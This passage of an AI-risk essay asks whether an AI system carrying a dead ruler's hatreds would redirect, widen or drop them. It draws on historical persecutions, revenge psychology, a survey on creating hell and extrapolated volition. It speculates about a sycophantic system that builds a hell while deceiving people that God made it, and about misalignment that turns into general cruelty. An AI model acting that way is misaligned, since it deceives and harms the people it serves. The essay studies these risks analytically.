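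By then "Zionist" had little to do with supporting a Jewish state. Communist officials had used the word since the early 1950s for any person of Jewish origin they wanted to attack, and in 1968 they applied it to some people who weren't Jewish. The commander of the air defence forces lost his post because of rumours and because his wife was Jewish. At the largest rally, a regional party boss named four enemies of the people, two of them Catholic writers. Propagandists accused "Zionists" of being Stalinists and American agents at the same time, and because no real person could fit that description, it couldn't limit who counted as an enemy.

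Stola describes the propaganda of Poland's Stalinist years as a "permanent campaign with changing objects". Its targets included Tito, the Catholic Church, better-off peasants and the Marshall Plan. The pattern continued into the 1960s. The party attacked the Catholic bishops a year before its campaign against Israel, and it turned on the reformers in Czechoslovakia before it had finished with the "Zionists". The organisation, the slogans and the trained staff stayed in place while the enemy changed, as we'd expect of an aim defined by role.

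Hatred was only part of the reason for the campaign. According to Stola, it discredited the student protesters, helped to keep industrial workers from joining them, weakened Gomułka's rivals in the leadership, and opened up jobs for ambitious younger officials. Stola thinks that crushing any real Zionists was among the least important goals. If living politicians turned the hostility on new targets because it was useful to them, a dead ruler's aims might not pass to new targets, since nobody would gain from redirecting them. But the politicians were exploiting a prejudice that had survived the murder of most of its targets, and Stola believes that many officials shared it.

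The prejudice survived the campaign too. The security service kept using anti-Jewish claims against the democratic opposition in the 1970s and 1980s. In DW's *Poland*, an article marking fifty years since the purge, Stola observes that slogans like those of 1968 had reappeared online.

### What makes a substitute acceptable

Psychologists have studied the same thing on a much smaller scale. *Vicarious Retribution* (Lickel, Miller, Stenstrom and colleagues, 2006) sets out a framework for cases in which someone avenges an attack on a fellow group member. The revenge often falls on a member of the attacker's group who had no part in the attack, so neither the avenger nor the person punished was involved in the original quarrel. A machine that punished Osk's great-grandchild for the mutiny would fit this pattern.

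*Revenge tastes sweet, even if it is not directed against the person who harmed us* (Sjöström, 2015) reports five studies of when people find it satisfying to punish a substitute for the offender. The first three varied how much the offender's group seemed like a single unit. People were more satisfied when the group was close-knit, and most satisfied when its members both interacted a lot and looked alike.

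The fourth study is the most relevant to a missing target. Sjöström wanted to know whether avengers were giving the substitute their just deserts or sending a message to the original offender. Revenge on a substitute was satisfying if the offender's group carried on as before, but not if the offender had left the group or the group had dissolved. In the fifth study, satisfaction was highest when both the offender and the substitute understood the reason for the revenge. In *What makes displaced revenge taste sweet*, Sjöström, Magraw-Mickelson and Gollwitzer (2018) similarly found across three further studies that people were more inclined to punish a substitute from a close-knit group, partly because they thought it would be an effective way to reach the offender.

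These results count against redirection in some of the ruler's cases. Osk is dead and can't receive a message, and death is a more complete departure than leaving a group. Dray has joined a federation, so the group that offended the ruler no longer exists in its original form. If the system's aims worked like the participants' desire for revenge, punishing Osk's great-grandchildren or the federation would be pointless. But the studies didn't test revenge for the acts of dead people, and what satisfies people only imperfectly predicts what they would do. People may also misjudge how revenge will feel, since *The paradoxical consequences of revenge* (2008) reports that those who punish keep brooding about the offender.

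The German towns seem to contradict this, because hostility there lasted for centuries after everyone in the original events had died. One explanation is that Sjöström's participants were responding to a particular wrong by a particular person, while the townspeople had learned to see Jews as a permanent danger. Revenge for one wrong depends on reaching the wrongdoer, but people can apply a belief about a group to any new member. If so, an aim like the one against Osk should be harder to redirect than an aim like the one against the Velli.

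Avengers don't need to believe that the substitute is guilty. In baseball, a pitcher may retaliate for an injured teammate by throwing at an opposing batter who did nothing wrong. Cushman, Durwin and Lively found that people who approve of this tend not to hold the batter morally responsible. Other people do blame the whole group, and use that blame to justify punishing any of its members. *Interventions highlighting hypocrisy reduce collective blame of Muslims for individual acts of violence and assuage anti-Muslim hostility* reports that people blame Muslims collectively less when someone points out their double standard. But the same correction would not affect a baseball fan who already knows that the batter is innocent.

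The same difference applies to machines. A system with a real theory of desert would spare Osk's innocent great-grandchild, while one that had learned only that someone must be punished for a mutiny would punish people whether or not they were guilty.

Seeing a substitute as an individual also reduces aggression towards them. *Personalization and differentiation as moderators of triggered displaced aggression towards out-group targets* describes an experiment in which the experimenter provoked participants, who were then provoked again by someone they believed belonged to another group. Participants were less aggressive if they had earlier learned how this person differed from the rest of the group, or had compared the person with themselves. A powerful AI system could know far more about each citizen than these participants knew about a stranger, but knowledge alone may not help. North Korean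 officials, for example, keep a file on every person and use it to assign that person to a category.

### Where hostility faded

France and Germany are the standard example of an enmity that ended. They fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, and people on both sides called the other country the hereditary enemy. In May 1950, five years after the last war ended, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed putting the two countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority. France had separated the Saar region from the rest of Germany after the war, but let it join West Germany in 1957 after the region's voters rejected a separate status. In January 1963 Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer signed a treaty of cooperation that committed their governments to regular meetings. The two countries set up a joint youth office the same year, and it has since sent millions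 of young people on exchanges.

The enmity between France and Germany ended while people who had held it were still alive. De Gaulle, who had been a German prisoner in the First World War and had led the Free French in the Second, signed the Élysée Treaty with West Germany at the age of 72.

The regime that invaded France had collapsed, and Allied courts had tried many of its surviving leaders, so the French could treat the new West German state as different from the old enemy. Both countries feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. Their economies grew quickly, and common institutions gave politicians a reason to keep cooperating. It's hard to say which of these changes mattered most. Goodwill between leaders was clearly not enough, since the French and German foreign ministers won the Nobel Peace Prize for reconciliation in 1926 and Germany still invaded France 14 years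 later.

Some of the French hostility toward Germany may have moved to the Soviet Union, but the French also had reasons to fear Soviet power that did not depend on leftover anger at Germany. If they had been looking for a new target for that anger, the Germans next door would have been an easy one, since they spoke the same language and lived in the same towns as the old enemy.

This is the most encouraging precedent for the aim against Dray. Like Dray, West Germany joined a larger union, and France, its old rival, came to see the union as a success. But the French were free to stop wanting Germany weak. A system with a fixed aim of keeping Dray humiliated might instead treat the federation as Dray's way of escaping.

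Hostility also faded in parts of Germany that Voigtländer and Voth studied. In towns that had belonged to the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading network in the north, a plague pogrom was essentially no guide to hostility in the 1920s and 1930s. Among towns without a medieval pogrom, Hanseatic members were about as anti-Semitic in the twentieth century as the rest, but among towns with one they were much less so, which suggests that they weren't just more tolerant from the start. The link between medieval pogroms and later hostility was also weaker in southern towns that were more open to trade, and in towns that grew quickly after 1750.

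Voigtländer and Voth think the most likely reason is migration, because fast-growing towns grew by taking in outsiders who hadn't learned the local hatreds. In a typical small town before 1820, only about 2 per cent of people in each generation were newcomers. At that rate, around two-thirds of a town's ancestry in 1820 would still go back to the people who lived there at the time of the plague in 1349, roughly 19 generations earlier (0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.68).

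It is hard to say whether hostility more often lasts or fades. Historians write about hatreds that led to violence, and a grudge forgotten over three generations leaves little to study. The cases of lasting hostility in this section therefore probably make it look more durable than it normally is.

### What people do that a machine might not

Each generation has to learn whom to hate, and the German evidence suggests that the hatred fades when too many people don't learn it. A machine that keeps its original goals wouldn't have to relearn them and wouldn't forget them, so waiting a generation or two would not help as it might with people. The human record may therefore make us too optimistic about whether such aims would fade in a machine.

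A machine's aims may also move to new targets less easily than the record suggests. A child who watches a passion play or hears a grandparent's stories has to work out who the villains are and what is wrong with them, and may reach a slightly different answer from the last generation's. Over several centuries these differences could turn a grievance about wells into one about a lost war. If a machine stored the ruler's aim against Osk precisely and never had to learn it from somebody else, the aim might stay fixed on Osk and lapse when Osk died.

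Persecution by humans also depends on cooperation. Edward Ochab, Poland's head of state in 1968, resigned in protest at the anti-Semitic campaign. It went ahead without him, but a campaign will fail if too many officials refuse to join, and nobody would be in a position to refuse if one system did all the work. On the other hand, nobody would be trying to get a purged colleague's job, a motive that helped keep the Polish campaign going.

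All this assumes that the same machine runs for two centuries. Engineers might instead replace it every few years with a new model trained on the old one's decisions. Each replacement would have to infer the ruler's aims from examples. If the examples contained many punished generals and little about why Osk was the first, the new model could easily infer that the aim had always been to punish generals.

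## The view that the aims widen into general cruelty

A new model trained on the old one's decisions might also learn something much broader, that the ruler's aim was to make people suffer. On this view, the system ends up with a goal of harming people in general. The disappearance of Osk and the Velli would then make little difference, because anybody could become a target.

### Two limits on ordinary retribution

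In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and colleagues argue that two limits normally restrain the desire for retribution. Most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want even those people to suffer extremely or forever. Some fanatical ideologies could remove both limits.

Fanaticism here means a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. If everyone who disagrees with the ideology is evil, a large part of humanity deserves punishment. If these people are also beyond redemption, no amount of suffering is enough.

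Multiplying the two limits gives the total punishment a ruler wants. A ruler who wants 1,000 mutineers jailed for ten years each wants 10,000 years of imprisonment. One who wants the same sentence for 1 per cent of a country of 10 million wants a million years. Without a limit on the sentence, the total grows for as long as the system can keep its prisoners alive, and Althaus and colleagues think advanced AI could make it possible to do so indefinitely at relatively little cost.

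This view directly challenges Habryka's argument that hatred has a limited scale. Althaus and colleagues agree that selfish wishes are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would be happy with a galaxy or two, but argue that moral wishes tend to grow with the resources available. Someone who punishes out of spite may eventually lose interest, but someone who thinks punishment makes the world better has a reason to punish every wrongdoer within reach.

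The essay is mainly about living fanatics who control AI systems. It mentions systems that inherit their creators' fanatical values, but doesn't discuss what such a system would do once the original enemies were gone. The ruler's aims could then widen in at least three ways. The system might treat Osk as just one example of an evil person, regard punishment as a necessary part of a just world, or have learned to value cruelty itself.

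### Osk as an example of evil

Suppose the ruler's orders gave Osk being evil as the reason for the punishment. A system that generalised from that reason would treat Osk as the first of many cases. It would be even less likely to run out of evil people than of traitors, because treason requires a state to betray, while people can be evil under any government. If the system judges people against a high enough standard, it will always find some who are evil.

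The system would still spare people it considers good, so this isn't yet general cruelty. How much that matters depends on how many such people there are. Althaus and colleagues write that fanatics sometimes think everyone who merely disagrees with them deserves punishment. They also warn that a future secular regime could build systems of torture for "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries", which is close to the ruler's third aim.

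A category of enemies can also grow through a purity spiral, in which members of a movement compete to prove their commitment by taking ever more extreme positions. This happened during the Terror in the French Revolution and during Mao's Cultural Revolution. Althaus and colleagues speculate that the same competition could keep expanding the definition of an enemy, so that there would always be someone left to punish. They admit that this is far-fetched as a forecast. A single machine would have nobody to compete with, but thousands of copies might compete if another system rewarded them for finding traitors.

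### Punishment as part of a just world

Some people's idea of a just world includes the suffering of the wicked. Althaus and colleagues quote Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, which makes their own happiness more delightful. On this view, a world with no one in hell would lack something. An aim to bring about a world that includes such suffering is an existence aim, and it can give a system a reason to create wrongdoers when none are left.

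The picture may even specify how many people should suffer. Althaus and colleagues cite two hadiths (reports of Muhammad's sayings) in which the damned outnumber the saved by 100 to 1 or 1,000 to 1. A machine that took the first ratio as an instruction would need 100 million victims for a paradise of one million people, and more whenever the paradise grew.

Building a hell is not part of religious teaching. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has advocated it, and they expect that most would call the idea blasphemous, because in Christianity and Islam only God may pass this judgment. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned will cease to exist. The danger comes from people who misread their scriptures, perhaps wilfully, and try to make them come true. There is some precedent for this, as the jihadist group Islamic State wasted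 resources holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle.

An AI system that is too eager to please might take the same step without being told to. Current language models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Althaus and colleagues imagine a far more powerful system that reshapes the world to match what its user believes. If the user expected to reach a paradise with a view of the damned, the system might build both the paradise and the hell and pretend that God had made them.

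This could happen even if the invented ruler weren't religious. Suppose the ruler was certain that traitors had infiltrated every ministry. A loyal country would prove the ruler wrong, so a system devoted to proving the ruler right might trick people into treason or force them to confess to it. During the Great Purge of the 1930s, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to fictitious treason and then executed them.

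It's less clear that a sycophantic system would continue after the ruler's death. If its only goal was the ruler's approval, it would have no reason to go on. It would continue if it had learned to make the ruler's beliefs true whether or not the ruler was there to see it. Althaus and colleagues call their version of the scenario conceivable but offer no evidence that a real system would behave like this.

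### Cruelty for its own sake

Someone who hates Osk wants Osk to suffer, but a sadist can be satisfied with any victim. Althaus and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claims that nothing brings as much euphoria as "hearing something wail in pain". This person doesn't seem to care who or what is wailing.

Althaus and colleagues think that people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are drawn to ideologies that justify what they already want to do, and that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have such traits to a high degree. A ruler's list of enemies may therefore be partly an excuse for cruelty. If the ruler had these traits, a system trained on the ruler's decisions might learn to be cruel in general rather than to punish only the people on the list. It wouldn't have to enjoy cruelty, only have the goal of causing suffering. Experiments on emergent misalignment are relevant to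 whether this could happen, because they show that training a language model on one narrow kind of harm can make it harmful more broadly.

Althaus and colleagues expect most sadists to do less harm than fanatics with the same power. Sadists' wishes tend to be self-centred and opportunistic, so other people may be able to make deals with them, whereas fanatics may regard any deal as a betrayal. This difference might disappear in a machine, because a system that had learned to maximise suffering could pursue that goal as systematically as any fanatic.

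### A survey about creating hell

Althaus and colleagues at first thought it extremely far-fetched that people might build a hell. They took the idea more seriously after surveying 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

They kept the answers of only 1,084 people. These respondents passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age or birth year, and did not seriously contradict themselves when asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever. Someone who answered 80 per cent to the first question and 50 per cent to the second was excluded, because the total was above 110 per cent.

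Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there is no hell, people should create one where everyone evil suffers extremely and forever. The second was that the respondent would, if possible, personally set up a system to inflict endless unbearable pain on those who deserve it. The third was that the world ought to have such a system.

Althaus and colleagues used two more questions to check whether people meant their answers. One asked how long the most evil people should be in unbearable pain, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "forever". The other asked what share of humanity deserves such pain forever. The researchers counted a respondent as "consistent and concerning" on a statement only if the person agreed with it, chose "forever" and gave a share of at least 1 per cent.

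| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create a hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless punishment | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so these respondents had in mind far more than a few notorious dictators. Across the whole sample, more than half thought that at least 1 per cent of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the share at 7 per cent or more, well over 500 million.

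People who wanted to create a hell also tended to score higher on sadism, with a correlation of 0.25. The sadism scale didn't ask whether anyone deserves to suffer, so the link doesn't come only from overlapping questions about retribution. Support for a hell also correlated with several signs of fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37. The strongest correlation was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, even if others disagree. These links are modest. Squaring the correlations suggests that sadism accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in support for a hell, and the strongest sign of fanaticism for about 14 per cent. Many supporters of a hell are probably neither especially sadistic nor especially fanatical.

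### How much weight the answers bear

Althaus and colleagues warn that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are unreliable. Some respondents probably rushed to earn more per hour, and may have used a question about evil people to express their dislike of such people. The wording may have shifted in translation, and the online samples didn't represent the countries' populations. For instance, 39 per cent of the Americans recruited through one survey company were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent of those recruited through another.

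The Pakistani respondents gave inconsistent answers. Only 13 per cent of the original sample passed the filters. Of those, about 51 per cent agreed that people should create a hell, but only 25 per cent both agreed and chose "forever", and only 10.5 per cent also thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

Careless answers probably don't explain the whole result. Three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreement, and "forever" was one of eleven durations, so someone answering at random would have met the full criterion about 4 per cent of the time (3/7 × 1/11 ≈ 0.04). The lowest figure for creating a hell is well over twice that. People who always chose the most extreme answer could have raised the figures, but a stricter sample of 748 people gave similar results, with slightly less support for punishment.

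The differences between countries are less reliable. Althaus and colleagues recruited British and American respondents through one company, and respondents from the other four countries, along with some more Americans, through another. Some of the differences may therefore come from who signs up for each company's surveys.

The survey is good evidence that more than a few eccentrics wish to punish a large category of people forever. It is much weaker evidence of how many would act on the wish. Althaus and colleagues point out that this gap between words and actions could shrink, because a powerful AI system might carry out a preference as soon as someone expresses it. For example, a ruler's angry remark about what traitors deserve could become policy.

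But none of the questions tested whether a narrow hatred becomes broader. The respondents who wanted to punish 7 per cent of humanity may always have felt that way. Nobody asked them whether they would want more evil people to exist if hell were empty. Their answers fit a conditional aim with a very large target, and such an aim would lapse if everybody became good.

### Punishing Hitler

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of punishing Hitler. He imagines leaving Hitler paralysed, blind, deaf and unable to speak, then giving him a painful cancer until "every moment feels like an infinity spent in the fires of hell". Sapolsky is adamant that he never wants to act on this. Althaus and colleagues use the fantasy to show that secular people have extreme retributive impulses too.

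Hitler died in 1945, twelve years before Sapolsky was born, so Sapolsky formed this wish after its target was dead. This shows that people can want to punish someone even when they know they can't.

Sapolsky's wish is still about Hitler, so it isn't an example of widening. Nothing in the passage suggests a desire to torture Hitler's relatives, other Germans or people in general. The fantasy limits who should suffer but not how much, which shows that a wish can lose the second limit and keep the first. A system with a wish like Sapolsky's might do nothing for centuries and then treat a reconstructed Hitler with unlimited cruelty, while leaving everybody else alone.

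### How lists of enemies grew

Historical evidence seems to count against the idea that the aims widen. Most perpetrators of atrocities set out to hurt particular enemies, not everyone. The German towns that stayed hostile to Jews for six centuries did not end up attacking all their residents.

Althaus and colleagues reply that fanatics often define the enemy broadly, sometimes including anyone who rejects part of the ideology. Stalin, for example, executed Trotskyists, who were communists themselves. In a 1937 toast, he promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the socialist state by their actions or even their thoughts, along with their kin.

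Islamic State's list of enemies grew in a similar way, through disputes over takfir, declaring a Muslim an unbeliever. The group considered it legitimate to kill unbelievers. According to Jihadica's *A House Divided*, the group's members disagreed about whether they also had to excommunicate anyone who hesitated to excommunicate unbelievers. If they did, they would then have to excommunicate anyone who defended the person who had hesitated, and so on.

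A rule like this can soon cover a whole country. Suppose 1 per cent of the population count as traitors, and each has three friends or relatives who refuse to denounce them. Punishing those who refuse adds another 3 per cent. If each of them also has three people who refuse to denounce them, and so on, the next two rounds add 9 and 27 per cent, for a total of 40 per cent, and the round after that takes in everyone else. People share friends, which would slow the spread, but the rule sets no limit on it.

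In a May 2016 statement described in MEMRI's *Dispute over Takfir Rocks ISIS*, Islamic State's leaders rejected this use of takfir because it would lead to an endless chain of takfir. The dispute continued, and *The Islamic State Expands Its Definition of Heresy* (Orton, 2017) reports that a ruling by the group's executive council on 17 May 2017 widened the range of Muslims it considered heretics. The group withdrew a memo on takfir that September and announced its "return to the truth", but the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that the infighting then got worse.

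The most extreme members were a threat to the group. Bunzel (2019), in *Ideological Infighting in the Islamic State*, reports that an early round of the dispute ended in 2014 with the execution of some "extremist" scholars and activists. Majalla's *The Bloody Split Within ISIS* reports that several thousand fighters eventually turned the ideology against the organisation, whose leaders killed many of them. This fits the account of fanaticism in Tietjen's *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* (2023), in which fanatics direct their hostility to dissent at outsiders, their own group and even themselves.

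So the objection is right about most persecutors but not all. Still, Stalin and Islamic State are weaker evidence for widening than they first appear. Both had plenty of enemies, real or imagined, when they began to add more, so neither case shows that running out of enemies makes people turn on everyone else. Both also kept some idea of who was loyal, even if few people met the standard.

Islamic State had a practical reason to stop the chain of excommunications, since excommunicating all its fighters would have left it unable to fight. A machine that ran its own factories and weapons might not need any human supporters, so it could keep applying the same rule until no one was left to condemn. It would be safer if its designers had given it a definition of a traitor that it couldn't revise.

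### Which aims could widen

A large number of victims doesn't by itself show that an aim has widened. A commenter on the essay points out that the Mongols committed enormous atrocities to build an empire, without considering their enemies evil. The essay's defenders reply that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and would be open to compromise. If the ruler had attacked Dray only for its land, the system would have no reason to hurt the people there once it held the land.

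The aim of keeping Dray humiliated is also hard to widen, because it involves ranking Dray below its neighbour, and countries can't all rank below one another. To humiliate all of humanity, the system would have to stop comparing countries and rank humanity below something else, such as itself.

Hatred of the Velli has a similar obstacle, since hating a people usually means preferring some other people. The aim against traitors does not, because the ruler could suspect anyone, even the most loyal minister. Osk's case depends on what the system learned from it. A system that retains a particular mutiny has little to generalise from, but one that retains only that Osk was evil could apply that judgment to anybody.

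Human successors can also narrow a definition of an enemy that a dead ruler had expanded. Althaus and colleagues note that China's Communist Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, though it still honours him on its banknotes. A system that had adopted the ruler's broadest definition of an enemy as a fixed goal could not make that change.

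## Whether learning and reflection would dissolve the hatred

A system with fixed goals would go on acting on the ruler's hatreds even after it discovered that they rested on mistakes. Its designers could instead have told it to follow the ruler's extrapolated volition, meaning what the ruler would want after learning more and reflecting further. That might not include punishing the Velli for a massacre they never committed. Whether it would depends largely on whether people's hatred comes from their beliefs or they adopt beliefs to justify hatred they already feel.

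### What the ruler would have wanted

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes a person's decision from their volition with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred decides to take box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His volition is to have box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

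Yudkowsky describes extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", which involves more than correcting a single fact. He wanted a powerful AI system to follow the combined wishes of all humankind, and "coherent" in the title "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" refers to this combining. A system that extrapolated only the ruler's volition would leave out the wishes of everyone who might object.

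In a darker example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, and he made up the reason afterwards. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky argues that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, and that killing Steve therefore isn't part of Fred's volition.

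If the ruler wanted to punish murderers and wrongly thought the Velli were murderers, the order to punish them is like Fred's request for box A. A ruler who simply hated the Velli is more like Fred in the example where he hates Steve, except that Fred already wanted to stop. If the ruler was proud of this hatred, a system couldn't remove it by making the ruler more like the person they wished to be.

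Sometimes nobody can predict what a person would want after reflection, which Yudkowsky calls spread. He suggested that a system should need much more confidence to act on such a prediction than to hold back because of one. If the predictions become too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down. Under rules like these, doubt about whether the ruler would have repented would protect the Velli. But Yudkowsky was unsure whether to build in the confidence rule from the start, and he thought the method's remaining problems might be impossible to solve. Nobody has yet extrapolated a real person's volition, so the arguments about what reflection would do to a tyrant rest on thought experiments.

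### Whether a better-informed Hitler would still hate

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a forum essay of May 2026, answers Habryka's argument about Putin. Its author doubts that cruelty without a strategic purpose is rare, and guesses that between 5 and 50 per cent of people would go on hurting others even if they felt perfectly secure. One commenter, also guessing, thinks that fewer than 5 per cent would want large-scale suffering after reflection, because otherwise the world would look very different, but finds it more plausible that at least 5 per cent would still take revenge on particular enemies or a whole class of them. The Velli have to fear this kind of revenge.

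In the essay's thought experiment, Hitler has godlike knowledge and complete control over his own mind. If he first learned enough economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that other things had caused the problems he blamed on Jews, and give up his anti-Semitism in embarrassment.

One commenter thinks anyone who really learned would lose their hatred. People who want to go to a Chinese restaurant lose interest when they hear it's closed, and nobody thinks their values have been corrupted, because they wanted a meal. On this view, hatred is also a way of getting something else, and a Hitler who saw what his hatred had brought him would no longer be the same man.

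According to the essay, Hitler might keep his hatred of Jews even after losing his reasons for it, much as people keep an acquired taste. Beer and blue cheese taste terrible to most people at first, but those who persist can come to love them and then have no wish to go back. People who never acquired the taste have no particular reason to start. Both states are stable, and a person's history determines which one they end up in. Hitler might likewise go on despising Jews because he enjoyed feeling superior to somebody.

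The commenter answers that some acquired pleasures don't last. After first taking a prescription opioid, the commenter couldn't stop thinking about it for a month, but eventually saw that it wasn't a good thing and stopped enjoying it. The commenter also argues that whether Hitler was superior is a question of fact, so he could have found out that he wasn't.

Learning would dissolve the hatred only if the ruler's belief in superiority depended on something that evidence can settle. A ruler who thought the Velli were stupid could learn that they weren't, but evidence couldn't correct the belief that being Velli itself made people inferior.

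The German towns whose hostility to Jews outlasted the original accusations give some support to the idea that people often hate first and find reasons later. But the townspeople never went through anything like ideal reflection, so we don't know what they would have felt if they had learned that every accusation was false.

Commenters on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* have a similar disagreement about hell. Habryka thinks that few people would still want sinners in hell if they knew everything. Thane Ruthenis replies that the wish may begin as obedience to God and then become part of a person's idea of a just world, in which case it could survive the loss of faith.

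### When the order of learning matters

In the essay's other version of the story, Hitler gains control over his own mind before he learns anything. He worries that changing his views might make him more like the Jews, so he fixes his Nazi ideals permanently, whatever he later learns. The two versions illustrate path dependence, since the same man ends up with opposite, stable values depending on which power he gets first.

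The order in which evidence arrives shouldn't matter to someone who only learns and reasons correctly. Suppose the ruler is 90 per cent sure that the Velli committed the massacre, or odds of 9 to 1. Then two independent pieces of evidence turn up. Some old letters are 3 times as likely to exist if the Velli were innocent, and a forensic report is 30 times as likely. Dividing the odds by 3 and by 30, in either order, leaves them at 1 to 10, or about a 9 per cent chance that the Velli are guilty.

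But the order does matter if the ruler can act halfway through, because the same evidence could then lead to lasting hatred or to none. After reading only the letters, the ruler is still 75 per cent sure that the Velli are guilty, and might decide to make the hatred permanent. After reading only the forensic report, the ruler is 23 per cent sure and has much less reason to do so.

Some commenters doubt that anyone would lock in their values like this. One argues that if Hitler hated Jews only because he blamed them for other problems, making the hatred permanent could only interfere with his real goals. That reply works if the ruler punished the Velli to keep the country safe. But a ruler who hated them for no further purpose would have a reason to protect the hatred, much as a loving parent would refuse a drug that removed the love.

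The obvious remedy, letting people learn everything before they can change themselves, also has a problem, according to the essay. Someone who knows all the facts but reasons badly can twist them to fit what they already think. They may need to become better at reasoning first, which is already a way of changing themselves.

Values can also drift without any single dramatic decision. The essay describes a long series of small changes, each of which looks like a reasonable trade, that eventually turns a decent person into a psychopath who is happy with the result. A commenter suggests trying out each change temporarily and then letting the earlier self decide whether to keep it. In a cruel ruler, this safeguard would protect the hatred, because the earlier self, who hated the Velli, could veto every step towards mercy.

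Another commenter points out that Yudkowsky's definition already covers path dependence, since the system is supposed to consider all the ways a person might develop. The system then has to weigh the version of the ruler who forgave the Velli against the version who locked the hatred in, and the commenter doesn't think Yudkowsky's paper explains how to do this.

Asking the reflective ruler which path was the right one wouldn't help, because a ruler brainwashed into either loving or hating the Velli would be glad of the brainwashing.

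### Whether reflection leads people to the same values

None of this would matter much if almost everybody ended up with similar values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Yudkowsky has argued that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. Someone who is wrong about the world makes predictions that fail, whereas nothing similar happens to someone with cruel values. He was explaining why AI systems might end up with goals we wouldn't want, but Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't apply to people as well. Evidence could show the ruler that the Velli were innocent of the massacre, but it couldn't show in the same way that the ruler was wrong to want them to suffer.

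People who think alike can still end up with very different goals. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday questions and often know the same people. But Carlsmith suggests that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for bliss and negative utilitarians would aim for nothingness.

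Carlsmith still thinks that a great many people would shape the future far better than an AI system with alien goals. But a future that is good for nearly everyone can still be bad for the Velli if the ruler never forgave them.

A commenter on the May essay looked for evidence among hereditary rulers who had lived without much pressure. About half seemed to have been pretty good rulers, while the others served the selfish interests of the nobles around them. Another commenter questioned whether the nobles were to blame, since blaming a king's advisers has always been convenient for the king. This informal survey gives no reason to think that a comfortable life reliably makes rulers kind.

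### Rulers who would refuse to reflect

The ruler might never start reflecting. Althaus and colleagues describe fanatics as absolutely certain that they are right, so fanatics may see no point in examining the evidence. One commenter on the May essay suggests that religious people might lock in their values so that they never lose their faith. In the comments on Habryka's essay, someone imagines a person obsessed with hating Bob who realises that reflection might lead to mercy, and so arranges the process to guarantee that Bob stays in pain.

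A critic of the essay on fanaticism objects that many people leave fanatical ideologies, or mellow a great deal, when their social surroundings change. This suggests that fanatical certainty is less permanent than it feels. But these people changed because they had new company, and a ruler alone with an obedient AI system might not have any. Yudkowsky tries to allow for this in his definition by asking what people would want if they "had grown up farther together".

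A dead ruler can't refuse to reflect, because the system is only predicting what reflection would have done. That prediction could include all the evidence the ruler avoided in life. But Yudkowsky says that a person's wishes about how to do the extrapolation should count, and a ruler who told the system never to question the order against the Velli has expressed such a wish. If the system followed that wish, it would keep punishing the Velli. Ignoring it would probably lead to better treatment for them, but it would then be harder to argue that the system was doing what the ruler wanted.

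The ruler may not have had a consistent wish. Suppose the ruler refused to discuss whether the Velli were innocent, but would have been furious to learn that an adviser had invented the massacre. Yudkowsky calls this kind of contradiction "muddle", and it gives the system another reason to hold back.

### What revenge does for the avenger

Psychologists can test whether revenge gives people what they expect from it, although they can't test ideal reflection. If revenge doesn't meet those expectations, the ruler may have been mistaken about what it would bring, like Fred when he asked for the wrong box.

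In the first experiment in *The paradoxical consequences of revenge*, students played an investment game for small sums with three partners, all simulated by a computer. One partner urged everybody to cooperate, then stopped contributing and finished with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. One group of students could pay to reduce this cheat's winnings, and 14 of 15 did. Their mood averaged 3.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among students who had no chance to punish. Ten minutes later, the punishers were also thinking about the cheat more. Yet they all believed they would have felt even worse without the chance to punish.

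Each group had only 15 students, but a later experiment by the same team produced the same result, with mood averaging 3.74 among punishers and 4.58 among students who couldn't punish. Students who watched another player punish the cheat averaged 4.33, which was not significantly better or worse than the average for students in a game without punishment. These onlookers are the closest match for a ruler who leaves the punishing to a machine.

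No other team appears to have repeated the experiment exactly, and related studies have found mixed feelings. idw, a German science news service, describes work by Andreas Eder and a colleague in which people who sought revenge felt more positive after taking it, but more positive still when nobody was punished. In WashU's *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms*, Eadeh and colleagues report that just reading about revenge worsened people's moods but also gave them some positive feelings.

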